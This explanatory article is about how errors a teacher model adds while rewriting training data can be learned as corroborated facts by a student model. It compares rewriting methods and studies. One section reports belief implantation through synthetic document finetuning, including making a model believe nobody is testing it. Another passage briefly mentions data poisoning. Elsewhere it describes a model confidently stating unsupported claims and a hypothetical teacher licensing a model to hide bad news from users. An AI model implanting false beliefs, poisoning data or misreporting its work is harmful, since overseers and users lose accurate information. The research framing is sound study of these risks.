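# How a teacher model's errors can become corroborated knowledge in a student model

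## How a teacher's addition can come to look like an established fact

Developers now train language models both on text that people wrote and on existing documents that another model has rewritten as cleaner prose, questions with answers, or lessons. *It's All Training* (2026), which presents an open training set made this way, notes that many recent major models rely on some form of rewriting, including Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. The model that rewrites the documents is the teacher model, and the model that learns from the result is the student model, which may be a later version of the teacher. A teacher sometimes adds a statement that the original document did not contain. If that statement turns up in many rewrites, the student may learn it as firmly as if many sources had agreed on it.

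Suppose a web page describes a reservoir completed in 1934 but doesn't give that year. A developer passes the page to a teacher and asks for richer, more informative text. The teacher adds "completed in 1931", an error that appears on no web page. The developer's software turns the teacher's version into 40 rewrites, including an FAQ, a tutorial and a summary, all with the wrong year. The student trains on all 40, and when someone later asks it for the year, it answers "1931" without qualification.

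### From web page to training text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In next-token training, the developer runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to make the tokens that actually followed more probable. Training reduces the loss, which for a single token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. If we treat the year as one token for simplicity, a student that gives "1931" a probability of 2% has a loss of about 3.9 on that token, and one that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.1. The formula does not depend on whether the year is right. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, the objective is a plausible continuation of the text rather than a true one.

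Rewriting means turning a source document into new training text of any kind. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a fairly small model paraphrase web pages in four styles: language for toddlers, Wikipedia-like English, terse and abstruse prose, and questions with answers. They mixed the paraphrases in equal parts with original pages, and training went about three times as fast. They chose paraphrase partly because it keeps the page's information without using the teacher as a "knowledge bank". Elaboration is rewriting in which the teacher adds explanation, connections or facts that the source lacks. The request for richer text about the reservoir was a request for elaboration.

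In practice, a teacher asked only to paraphrase can also add knowledge of its own. Student models trained by Maini and colleagues did unusually well on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. A student trained on paraphrases alone scored 44.0%, against at most 38.9% for the models trained on ordinary text. Maini and colleagues suggest that the teacher was already correcting misconceptions as it rephrased. If so, it was adding knowledge during what was supposed to be plain paraphrase, and the additions happened to be good ones. They did check for such additions by comparing the overall meaning of 1,000 samples with their originals, and found the two very close, but this measure would barely change if the teacher had added a single year to a text.

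An added claim is a factual statement in the rewritten text that the source does not support, whether it is true or false. Often nobody can tell which. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a project in which models write encyclopedia articles from what they learned in training, includes an audit of 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that the audit confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share it found to be false stayed under 2%. The rest could not be checked. *LLMPEDIA* takes this as a sign that outside evidence does not cover the obscure things a model has learned, not that the model makes more errors. That may be so, but a claim that nobody can check may still be false, and the completion year of a minor reservoir could easily be such a claim.

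### Forty rewrites, one source

The root source of a claim is the document or observation it originally came from. The dam's height can be traced to the web page, or to any survey the page relied on, but the year 1931 can be traced only to the teacher's own output.

Two reports are independent if, given the truth, an error in one does not make the same error in the other more likely. Suppose a local newspaper sent a reporter to the opening ceremony and the water company kept a construction log. If the reporter got the year wrong, that would not make the company's clerk more likely to get it wrong too. The 40 rewrites are almost completely dependent, since a reader who has seen "1931" in one can predict it in the other 39.

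Corroboration is the increase in a claim's probability justified by agreement between independent sources. If the newspaper and the log both give 1934, someone who doubted the date should now doubt it much less, because two unconnected mistakes would seldom produce the same wrong year. Agreement between rewrites of a single source justifies almost no increase. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) point out in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that the two-source rule used in newsrooms requires independent sources, not just separate publications. Intelligence analysts use the term "circular reporting" for the mistake of treating reports that share a source as independent.

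Training does not record which sources gave the year as 1931, and the loss has no term for whether they all trace back to one. Each occurrence of the year is another token to predict and, until the student predicts it well, pushes the student further toward 1931. Calling a claim "corroborated" in a student therefore means only that repetition raises the student's confidence in it the way agreement among independent sources should.

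Three better-known problems can look similar. If the web page had given 1931, the teacher would only have copied its source's error, and comparing the rewrite with the page would have revealed no discrepancy. In data poisoning, someone plants the falsehood deliberately, for instance by compromising the teacher or another stage of the pipeline, a risk that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Model collapse is the loss of quality and variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on earlier models' output, whereas the reservoir's wrong date can arise after only one round of such training.

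### What has to go wrong

Four things must happen before the student confidently gives the wrong year. The teacher adds a false claim, the teacher's uncertainty is lost when the claim becomes plain text, the claim is repeated many times, and the student learns it without giving the repetitions less weight for their common origin. It helps to consider these steps separately because each has its own evidence and remedies.

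Accounts of reservoirs usually contain a year, so a teacher model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to supply one even when it has none. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that a false continuation can become more probable than the true one when the correct fact is rare in the training text, as it would be for an obscure reservoir.

The closest measured parallel to the reservoir example comes from medicine, where the failure is almost exactly the same. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) took 1,000 exam cases that a model had retold in the voices of patients and had other models turn them back into clinical vignettes, with instructions to keep every fact and add nothing. Such vignettes normally open with the patient's age, and in 34% of the rewrites the models stated a numeric age that the account did not give. Half of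 these ages were off by eight years or more. Depending on the voice, 19% or 29% of the rewrites also contained a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account. About 12% of the invented values matched the original exam case, so the models sometimes seem to have remembered the textbook, and those additions were true. The rates ranged from 5% to 39% across models. These were open models of up to 24 billion parameters, and they were rewriting in order to answer exam questions, not to produce training text, so the figures do not carry over to a current teacher.

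In *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026), Huang, Sun and colleagues had a teacher rewrite 13.6 million French medical documents as training text and told it to invent no facts, values or entities. A judge flagged invented facts in 9.0% of the 501 pairs of source and rewrite checked. If those pairs are typical, more than a million of the rewritten documents contain invented facts. Their student learns to fill in masked words instead of predicting the next token, so the audit is evidence about the teacher only. Developers can greatly reduce the rate of unfaithful output. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), a one-billion-parameter teacher produced faithful questions and answers only 34.8% of the time, counting off-topic questions as failures, and 96.1% of the time after training that rewarded faithfulness. All these teachers were supposed to stay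 with the source, whereas the teacher in the reservoir case was told to enrich it.

Next, the teacher's uncertainty has to be lost. Suppose that when the teacher reaches the year, its probabilities are 35% for 1931, 30% for 1934, and the rest spread over other years. The software draws one token, and the page now reads "1931", with no trace of the 35%. Distillation, which is training a student on a teacher's outputs, can preserve these probabilities if the developer passes on the full set for each token, but a rewritten document contains only the token drawn. The teacher could have written "probably in the early 1930s", but FAQs seldom include such hedges.

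The tone of a model's prose doesn't reliably mark what it has made up, either. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a session in which the model Fable 5 produced accurate tables from a researcher's result files, along with three unsupported claims about the study's design, all in the same confident tone. The researcher caught the claims by noticing inconsistencies and going back to the files. This single incident doesn't show how often such errors occur, but a student trained on the transcript would have had little to help it tell the two kinds of statement apart. *It's All Training* describes a related danger in its own corpus, that giving every question a confident answer teaches the student always to answer. To counter this, 20% of its training queries were made to end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge.

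Developers multiply the text on purpose. The same team expanded every source passage a hundredfold, so 40 rewrites of a page about a reservoir is modest. But the effect depends on when the teacher adds the year. In the reservoir case, one enriched version feeds all the rewrites, so a single draw becomes 40 statements. If the teacher had gone back to the original page each time, with the probabilities above, it would have written 1931 in about 14 of the rewrites, 1934 in about 12 and other years in the rest, and this disagreement would have restored some of the lost uncertainty in the student. Separate rewrites would still agree as closely as copies do if the teacher gave the wrong year a probability close to 1, or if the software always picked the most probable token.

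The student's training loss has no term for whether texts share a common origin. The student could still learn to discount text of a certain kind if doing so helped it predict the rest of its training data. Whether and when this happens is an empirical question.

Most of the direct evidence concerns models that read repeated claims in a prompt. Metales and colleagues showed models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. With one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the false claims and phi4 accepted 21%. With three identical reprints under different outlets' names, they accepted 71% and 90%, and a note that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to either model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, rejected every claim that carried the note. Without the note, three differently worded reports raised its acceptance from 64%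 to 100%, significantly higher than the 76% for three identical ones. This is a concern for anyone who makes rewrites, because rewrites are meant to vary the wording. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) proposes, as a working hypothesis, that models treat repeated assertions as if they were independent evidence. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), instructions to consider the credibility of sources weakened the effect of repetition but did not remove it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models strongly discount exact repetitions, but this is only partly reassuring because forty rewrites are not exact repetitions.

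Training also differs from prompting because the student never sees the 40 texts together. Metales and colleagues simulated training too, using a small model that kept learning from a stream of reports in which each lie arrived as one original and ten verbatim copies. When the model trained on every report, it absorbed 86% of the lies about invented people. When it accepted each claim only at the first report, it absorbed 83%, a difference within the noise. But the model also kept rehearsing accepted claims from a memory buffer, so it saw them more than once in either case, and the result doesn't show that repetition hardly matters. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 generated documents for each false fact, a thousand times as many as the 40 texts that give the reservoir's wrong year. That model often held to the falsehood even when directly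 challenged.

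## Deciding how much the rewriting model may add

The error about the reservoir began with a request for richer text. If the developer had asked for a plain paraphrase, the teacher would have been less likely to supply a year. A developer therefore has to decide early how much the teacher may add. Existing methods range from closed rewriting, where every fact in the new text must come from the source, to free generation, where the teacher receives a topic and writes from what it learned in training, as a model did for the open dataset Cosmopedia. Most methods lie somewhere between. They can be compared by whether their instructions would give the teacher any reason to include the year the reservoir was completed.

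### Staying with the page

In WRAP, a 2024 method, Maini and colleagues chose paraphrase to avoid relying on the teacher's own knowledge, so the teacher has little room to add facts. It restates a web passage in a given style. If a passage about a dam omits the completion year, the prompt doesn't ask for it, but an encyclopedic style can still lead the teacher to add one, since encyclopedia articles about dams usually give it.

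NVIDIA used the approach on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC, a dataset for which its researchers rephrased about two trillion tokens. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, reprint its five prompts, which vary considerably in strictness. The "Extract Knowledge" prompt asks the teacher to turn a page into textbook-like passages and says it may not add or alter details. "Distill" asks for a condensed paraphrase with only the information in the original. "Knowledge List" asks for facts and figures, each of which the text must support. "Wikipedia" asks for a paraphrase in encyclopedic English and has no rule about additions.

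Such rules help only when the teacher follows them, and the teacher Huang and colleagues used on French medical documents did not always follow them.

BeyondWeb, a 2025 method from the company DatologyAI, includes a prompt called "Summarize", which the teacher uses to write a standalone summary of a page. Summaries mostly remove facts, but someone who reads only the summary needs some context, and the teacher may add context that isn't on the page, such as when a dam was built.

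### Formats with gaps to fill

Nemotron-CC's remaining prompt is "Diverse QA Pairs". The teacher must write up to eight questions about a page and answer them correctly. It should concentrate on facts in the text, but the permitted question types include comparisons and problems in mathematics or physics, whose answers may need outside knowledge. The instructions also require correct answers rather than answers supported by the page. If the page omits the reservoir's completion date, a teacher can ask for it and follow the instructions by correctly answering 1934 from memory, but it may also answer 1931 by mistake while trying to follow them.

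Niklaus and colleagues wrote four further prompts, for FAQs, tables, tutorials and mathematical word problems. The FAQ prompt leaves a lot of room for additions. It lets the teacher infer what readers would ask and requires a direct answer to each question, but it doesn't say what to do when the page has no answer. In one published sample, an FAQ about heart monitors for children, the last question is whether insurance covers the devices. The answer is that some plans do, which a teacher could write without any source. A teacher may also add information to fill an empty table cell, and it has to make up numbers for a word problem if the page has too few. The tutorial prompt leaves less room for additions because it tells the teacher to preserve the essential information and arrange it in clear steps.

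Even plain reformatting can produce a false claim. From one web page about Paul Revere Williams, a Los Angeles architect, the teacher made a table of his notable clients and a tutorial, both of which list Ellen DeGeneres as a client. Williams died in 1980, when DeGeneres was in her early twenties and not yet famous. Presumably she lived much later in a house he had designed, and the teacher confused owners with clients. Niklaus and colleagues print the rewrites without the page, so the mistake may have come from the page itself, but either way it now appears in two rewrites with different formats.

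### Asking for more than the page contains

REWIRE, a 2025 method for rewriting low-quality web pages, presents each page to the teacher as an assistant's draft. The teacher identifies the task the draft was meant for, writes out the reasoning of the expert best suited to it, and then writes an improved version using details from the draft. An expert on reservoirs would almost certainly include the completion date, so playing this role may lead the teacher to add one that the page doesn't give.

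BeyondWeb also has a "Continue" prompt, which has the teacher read a page and write what might come next in the same style. The whole output is therefore an addition. Some sentences may repeat facts from the page, but any new fact comes from the teacher's knowledge or is a guess.

EntiGraph is a method for teaching a model the contents of a small, specialized collection of documents. Yang (2026) explains in *Continually Self-Improving AI* that ordinary further training does this very inefficiently. In EntiGraph, the teacher lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes about how some of them relate. Suppose the reservoir page mentions a water company and an engineer in separate paragraphs. When the teacher has to write about their relation, it may state that the company hired the engineer in 1929. *It's All Training* criticizes EntiGraph because it can introduce claims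 that the source lacks.

The same paper criticizes Active Reading for having no step that verifies facts. In that method, a model devises its own strategies for studying a document and uses them to write study material. An unsupported fact can enter whenever a strategy calls for background or an example that the document doesn't provide. The method has still been effective. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of study material generated from Wikipedia, beat much larger models at answering factual questions from memory.

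Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining (SBP) uses no instructions at all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, had a model learn from real documents what a related document looks like. Their software first finds pairs of similar documents and discards any pair that shares a run of 13 tokens. The teacher then trains on the remaining pairs to maximize

Σ log *p*(*d*₂ | *d*₁),

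which is the log-probability of the second document given the first, summed over all pairs. Finally, the teacher sees one real document and generates a new one to go with it.

This training teaches the model to add things. In nearly every pair, *d*₂ has facts that *d*₁ lacks, and the teacher reduces its loss by making those facts more probable. Yang and colleagues interpret the process with the formula

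P(*d*₂ | *d*₁) = ∫ P(*d*₂ | *c*) P(*c* | *d*₁) d*c*.

On this reading, the teacher infers from the first document a concept *c* that both documents share, then writes the second document from that concept. The formula assumes that the first document influences the second only through the concept. If the concept is something like "rural reservoirs", the teacher need not keep the height the page gives for our dam and can write any height that suits a rural reservoir.

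One of their examples starts from a forum post about coffeehouses in San Diego. The post praises Caffe Calabria and complains that Café Lestat has good beans but average baristas. One of the generated articles instead describes Café Lestat as the stand-out, with amazing baristas. It also includes figures that are not in the post as printed: just under 100 coffee shops in San Diego, almost half of them on a single avenue.

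### Why developers want elaboration

Developers accept this risk partly because good text is running out, and training repeatedly on the same text helps only up to a point. Earlier research that Yang and colleagues cite found almost no loss from up to four passes over the same data, and rapidly diminishing returns after about 40.

Training on new text about the same subjects can work better than repeating the original text more times. In the smaller of two SBP experiments, students with three billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens. The baseline student repeated 10 billion tokens of real text 20 times. A student that trained on the same real text plus SBP documents averaged 2.3 percentage points higher on six question-answering tests, and a student with 20 times as much real text averaged 5.5 points higher. SBP therefore provided about 42% of the gain from the real text that the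 developers had withheld. With a trillion training tokens, the gains were 0.8 points from SBP and 1.7 from additional real text.

Another reason to rewrite text is to expand a small specialized collection. *It's All Training* generated about 460 million tokens from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and Wikipedia articles. Further training on the result raised a small model's accuracy on a telecommunications test from 41.6% to 56.7%. Rewriting also makes low-quality pages usable. When Niklaus and colleagues replaced half of a student's high-quality web text with tutorials made from such pages, the student's average test score rose from 11.82 to 12.99.

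Much of this benefit may come from new wording, new questions and connections that the original left implicit. A developer who wants those may not want new dates and names, but a teacher told to enrich a page can add both kinds of material in the same sentence.

### The FinePhrase experiments

Niklaus and colleagues compared many of these prompts under the same conditions and used the results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens. In their standard experiment, Gemma 3 1B, a teacher with one billion parameters, rewrote high-quality web pages. A new student with 1.2 billion parameters then trained on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original. The researchers averaged the student's scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning, language understanding, arithmetic and the use of tables.

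| Training text | Rule about new facts in the prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | None; the task may need new numbers | 15.31 |
| Tables | None | 14.83 |
| Diverse QA Pairs | Focus on details in the text; answers must be correct | 14.58 |
| FAQs | None; the teacher may infer questions | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | None; preserve essential information | 14.30 |
| DCLM, a curated web dataset | Not rewritten | 13.77 |
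| Continue | None; the task is to write new text | 13.73 |
| REWIRE's guided rewrite | None; the task is to improve the draft | 13.72 |
| Distill | No new claims | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia | None | 13.14 |
| Knowledge List | The text must support each point | 13.11 |
| Summarize | None | 13.01 |
| The source pages alone | Not rewritten | 11.82 |
| Extract Knowledge | No added or altered details | 11.81 |

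The three prompts with strict rules all scored below DCLM, but the rules probably weren't the cause, since the Wikipedia and Summarize prompts did no better without them. Tables and tutorials scored well, although neither task requires a new fact. Format seems to matter more than permission to add. If so, a developer could forbid additions and keep most of the gain. Niklaus and colleagues did not run the same prompt with and without a ban, which would have tested this directly. They also warn that part of the gain may come from structured text resembling the tests.

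They then varied the size of the teacher. With the word-problem prompt, the student scored 15.31 with the one-billion-parameter teacher and 14.76 with a 27-billion-parameter teacher. The gap is small, given that repeated runs of similar experiments had standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.49. Still, the larger teacher brought no overall benefit, and students of three other sizes also scored higher with the smaller teacher.

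The small teacher's lead in the average score comes entirely from one reading test, SQuAD v2, where its student scored 53.8 against 42.1. On GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, the student's score rose with every increase in the teacher's size, from 10.6 with 270 million parameters to 14.3 with 27 billion. Mistakes in the word problems would be most likely to hurt arithmetic.

Larger teachers also helped with some of the more open prompts. With the "Continue" prompt, a teacher with 12 billion parameters raised the score from 13.73 to 14.79 when it started from high-quality pages, but not when it started from poor ones. With REWIRE's prompt, a teacher with four billion parameters raised the score from 13.72 to 14.58. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the REWIRE result to the prompt's complicated format. Another possibility is that a teacher needs more knowledge when it has to add more.

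The study's 12 tests would have revealed the wrong year for the reservoir only if one of them had a question about that reservoir. The researchers also measured how varied the rewrites were, how well they followed the required format, and how many contained passages from the tests, but none of these measures compares a rewrite with its source. The closest they came was checking whether the equations in the word problems were right. Among teachers of similar size, SmolLM2 got 57.3% of its equations right and Qwen 3 got 78.9%. Yet across the four structured formats, students averaged 16.55 with SmolLM2's rewrites and 14.49 with Qwen 3's. Niklaus and colleagues credit the greater variety of SmolLM2's text. A developer who chose between these two teachers by their students' scores would have chosen the one that got more equations wrong.

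The result for small teachers therefore holds only for test scores and isn't evidence about faithfulness. The teacher in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* was just as small, and it was usually unfaithful until its developers trained it to be more faithful.

### How often generated text is wrong

Yang and colleagues did count errors in SBP's output. They sampled 10,000 documents from each set and used automated fact-checking to find those with at least one verifiable factual error. These made up 15.1% of synthetic documents in the 200-billion-token experiment and 8.7% in the trillion-token experiment, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The teacher in the larger experiment was trained on five times as much real text, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the error rate falls toward that of real text as the teacher's training data grows. The share of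 synthetic documents irrelevant to their source was also lower in the larger experiment, at 7.8% compared with 25.6%.

The trillion-token experiment used 125 billion synthetic tokens. If the synthetic documents were about as long as the real ones, which averaged some 830 tokens, there were about 150 million of them, and even at the lower rate about 13 million contained an error. The number of false statements could be considerably higher, because this count includes a document with five errors only once and leaves out invented details that no available evidence contradicts.

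The fact-checking compared each document with established knowledge rather than with its source page, so a true addition passes and an error copied from the source counts against the teacher. In their audit, Huang and colleagues instead looked for claims that were absent from the source, whether or not they were true. Their 9.0% and SBP's 8.7% therefore measure different things, and the similarity is a coincidence. A developer who wants to know about added errors needs both comparisons, because an added error is both absent from the source and false.

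In the experiment where 15.1% of the synthetic documents contained an error, the student still improved by 3.4 points on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. Presumably most of what it read was right, and few of the errors concerned anything on the test.

### SYNTH and the attempt to ground every answer

SYNTH, the dataset that *It's All Training* presents, is meant to provide the variety that elaboration brings without the invented facts. Its developers divided 58,698 Wikipedia articles into passages. One model receives a passage and a set of randomly chosen constraints, such as the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of person asking, and writes a question. A second model receives the question, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. Every passage goes through this process 100 times.

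The teacher is given relevant evidence for each answer, so it has less need to guess, but unsupported facts can still get in. A question may ask for something the passage lacks. Some questions are meant to end in a refusal or a hedge, but the teacher has to recognize when to give one. It can also attach facts from the neighboring passage to the wrong subject, such as giving our reservoir the completion date of one in the next valley, or add facts from its earlier training. *It's All Training* doesn't describe any check of finished answers against their passages, so the safeguard is the evidence the teacher is given before it writes.

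The team tested the resulting students' accuracy by asking them and other models about 500 subjects from the Wikipedia articles. A judge model split each reply into individual claims and marked each one as supported by the article, contradicted by it, or neither. Factual precision is *S* / (*S* + *C*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *C* the number of contradicted ones. A stricter score also penalizes claims that the article doesn't settle. It is the supported share of all claims in a reply, averaged over subjects.

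| Model | Training tokens | Factual precision | Supported share of all facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH student, 56 million parameters | 180 billion | 42.9% | 16.3% |
| SYNTH student, 350 million | 200 billion | 65.1% | 32.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4 trillion | 61.8% | 26.6% |
| SYNTH student, 600 million | 158 billion | 79.3% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3, 600 million | about 36 trillion | 65.7% | 31.6% |
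| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | about 5 trillion | 77.4% | 29.5% |
| SYNTH student, 13 billion, 1 billion active | 50 billion | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| OLMoE, 7 billion, 1 billion active | about 5.1 trillion | 82.6% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-MoE, 16 billion, 2.8 billion active | about 2 trillion | 82.9% | 38.3% |

The last three models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The SYNTH students did very well for the amount of text they trained on, and they led on the stricter score in each size class where the team had other models to compare. The largest SYNTH student was slightly behind both of its rivals on precision, although *It's All Training* claims the lead on both measures in every class. These differences are about a percentage point, within the margin of error.

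The team then tried 600 subjects from Wikipedia articles outside the collection. The largest SYNTH student declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the subjects it had studied. When it did answer, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. OLMoE, which had trained on far more of the web, declined only 7% of the time and kept a precision of 81%. SYNTH thus taught its student a limited set of subjects well and made it usefully more likely to decline on others. However, the 199 answers the student still attempted contained 596 contradicted facts, or about three each.

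The experiment can't show that grounded rewriting produces more truthful students than ungrounded rewriting, because nobody trained a student on ungrounded rewrites of the same articles. The models in the table differ in size, design, data and amount of training, and only the SYNTH students' training data covered each of the 500 subjects a hundred times. The team did train otherwise identical students on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, but that compares synthetic text with human text. The refusals may also come from training questions that were meant to end in a refusal, which a developer could add to an ungrounded dataset too. When a student contradicts an article, the test doesn't show whether the teacher made the mistake or the student recalled a correct answer incorrectly.

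SYNTH also did poorly in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues. It scored 10.03, the lowest of the four existing synthetic datasets they tested, below Cosmopedia at 10.33 and far below DCLM at 13.77. On TriviaQA it scored 6.1 against DCLM's 13.8, which is unsurprising for a dataset built on fewer than 60,000 articles. But *It's All Training* reports that SYNTH beat both kinds of human text by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions. These results could both be right, because the studies used different setups. Niklaus and colleagues trained for 21 billion tokens and gave three worked examples with each test question, while the SYNTH team trained for about 158 billion and let its student reason before answering, as it had learned to do. Grounding may be worth the narrower coverage when a developer cares about a known body of facts, but it is a weaker choice as the only source of general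 knowledge.

In SYNTH, the teacher's reasoning includes symbols that mark single claims as certain or uncertain. These could be useful even in a less strict method, because they preserve some of the teacher's doubt in the text. The largest student learned to use them. About 50% of its facts were supported when its reasoning contained mostly marks of certainty, compared with 41% when it contained mostly marks of doubt. In the 56-million-parameter student, the marks had no relation to accuracy.

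### Documents about the model itself

Developers also train models on documents that explain how the model should behave and why. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that documents about Anthropic's constitution, which states how the company's model Claude should act, helped reduce misbehavior in older Claude models. Elaboration is valuable in these documents because reasons and examples make a principle easier to apply.

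But a teacher writing such documents may add claims about the student itself. Suppose a developer's principles require honesty with users, and the teacher, in explaining why, adds that the model may hide bad news from someone who is upset. The developer's own text is the only authority on whether that is correct, and it may not cover the case. A false claim about the reservoir stays false however many students learn it, but a student that learns this claim may begin to act on it, which would make the claim true of that student. A sensible compromise is to let the teacher invent scenes and characters freely, but to require a supporting passage in the developer's text for every statement about what the model is, values or may do.

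### Choosing a method

The methods below are ordered roughly from those that let the rewriting model add the least to those that let it add the most. The suggested uses are a judgment, since the studies did not measure false additions in the same way.

| Method | What the teacher may add | Suitable uses |
|---|---|---|
| Extract Knowledge, Distill, Knowledge List | Nothing, if it obeys the prompt | Medical, legal and other text where details matter |
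| WRAP, Wikipedia, Summarize | New wording; context may slip in | General web text |
| Tables and tutorials | Structure; entries for empty cells | Factual text, with an added ban on new facts |
| SYNTH | Questions, reasoning, links to a similar passage | A known body of facts with reliable sources |
| Diverse QA Pairs and FAQs | Questions, and answers the page may lack | Factual text, if the teacher may leave a question unanswered |
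| Word problems | Numbers and calculations | Arithmetic practice about invented people and places |
| EntiGraph and Active Reading | Relations, explanations, background | Small specialized collections, with a check on each new claim |
| REWIRE | Whatever an expert would include | Poor pages with few facts worth preserving |
| Continue and SBP | Most of the content | General language ability, when real text is scarce |
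| Free generation, as in Cosmopedia | Everything | Stories, exercises and style, where few facts are at stake |

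## Predicting whether the student will learn an added error

Even a careful rewriting method lets some errors through, and a student learns some of them better than others. Whether our student answers "1931" depends on how often that year appears in the training texts, how varied those texts are, and whether they agree with one another. It also depends on how probable the student already considered the year, and perhaps on whom the texts name as their source. Researchers have studied each of these factors, but mostly one at a time and seldom with text from a real rewriting pipeline.

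### Implanting false facts on purpose

Much of the best evidence comes from synthetic document finetuning. Researchers train a model on many generated documents that all take a chosen claim for granted, so that the model behaves as though the claim were true. They do this mainly to prepare safety tests, for example by convincing a model that nobody is testing it. The procedure closely resembles a rewriting pipeline with an error chosen in advance.

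Slocum and colleagues picked 24 false facts. For each, they started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. A model then planned and wrote documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and revised each document once. The documents averaged about 500 tokens. The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Llama 3.3 70B for each fact, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

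The false facts differed in how much the model already knew that contradicted them. Some concerned events after its training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Some contradicted news from before the cutoff. Others were plausible technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane, and a few were blatantly false, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

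One copy learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Besides asking it for the temperature, the researchers had it write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Outside the blatant group, the finetuned models generally used their false facts in such tasks. Telling a model that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles lowered its belief only slightly. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning didn't help either.

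The blatantly false facts stayed brittle. The copy trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text asserting it. Slocum and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell true statements from false ones using the internal activations of a smaller Llama model. The classifier identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but none of those about events after the training data ended and only two of the five about earlier events.

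In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on 10,000 documents about one false fact. They then checked whether the models' activations encoded words such as "false" and "wrong" while the models answered. The activations still encoded such words for other false statements, but not for the one the copy had learned. The copies also became worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones.

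A wrong completion year for a minor reservoir is much more like the plausible facts than like inverse-cube gravity. The best match is probably the group about recent events, where the model had nothing to unlearn. But that group is also the least informative, because the model already gave the false versions high probability before finetuning. The researchers had chosen surprising real events, and the false version was often just that the event hadn't happened.

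### Forty rewrites and forty thousand documents

Slocum and colleagues also finetuned models on smaller sets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. Other studies found learning from far fewer examples, so 40 rewrites may still matter in some kinds of training.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes small models that were shown invented facts at different rates during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) compares verbatim repetition of passages with paraphrases. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) finetuned models on ten short sentences per invented fact and repeated the set in every epoch (one pass through the data). The table counts one exposure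 each time a model trains on a text that states the fact.

| Study | Training | Effect of more exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | Finetuning a 70-billion-parameter model on documents about one false fact | Belief usually emerges between 2,000 and 10,000 |
| *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* | Pretraining 360-million-parameter models with invented facts mixed in | Accuracy climbs quickly up to about 300 and levels off near 1,000 |
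| *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* | Verbatim passages, models of 7 billion parameters and up, small batches | Gains stop at about 20, then accuracy falls sharply |
| *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* | Paraphrases, same conditions | Gains continue through about 40 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Finetuning models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten sentences per fact | Models learn the facts over repeated epochs, larger ones faster |

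The gap probably exists partly because many of the false facts in the first row had to replace something the model already knew, and the tests went well beyond recall. The invented facts in the other studies had nothing to replace. A false completion year for an obscure reservoir has little or nothing to replace, so the lower figures are probably the better guide.

The relationship between exposures and recall is also roughly logarithmic, so the first few dozen exposures raise recall much more than the last few dozen. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicted whether OLMo, an open model with public training data, could recall it. On a logarithmic scale, 40 is a little over halfway from 1 to 1,000, so 40 exposures aren't negligible beside 1,000. This doesn't mean they would bring a student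 halfway to certainty, because nobody has shown that the curve keeps its shape at the low end.

The student may also read each rewrite more than once. Four passes over 40 rewrites make 160 exposures, and four passes over a hundredfold expansion make 400, which is beyond the steep part of the curve for the 360-million-parameter models. Repeated passes seem to count as exposures. When Slocum and colleagues cut the number of different documents but held the total amount of training constant, belief hardly fell for the more plausible facts, though it did fall for the less plausible ones. For one of the less plausible facts, it fell from 80% to 50% when the model read 2,000 documents many times instead of 40,000 once.

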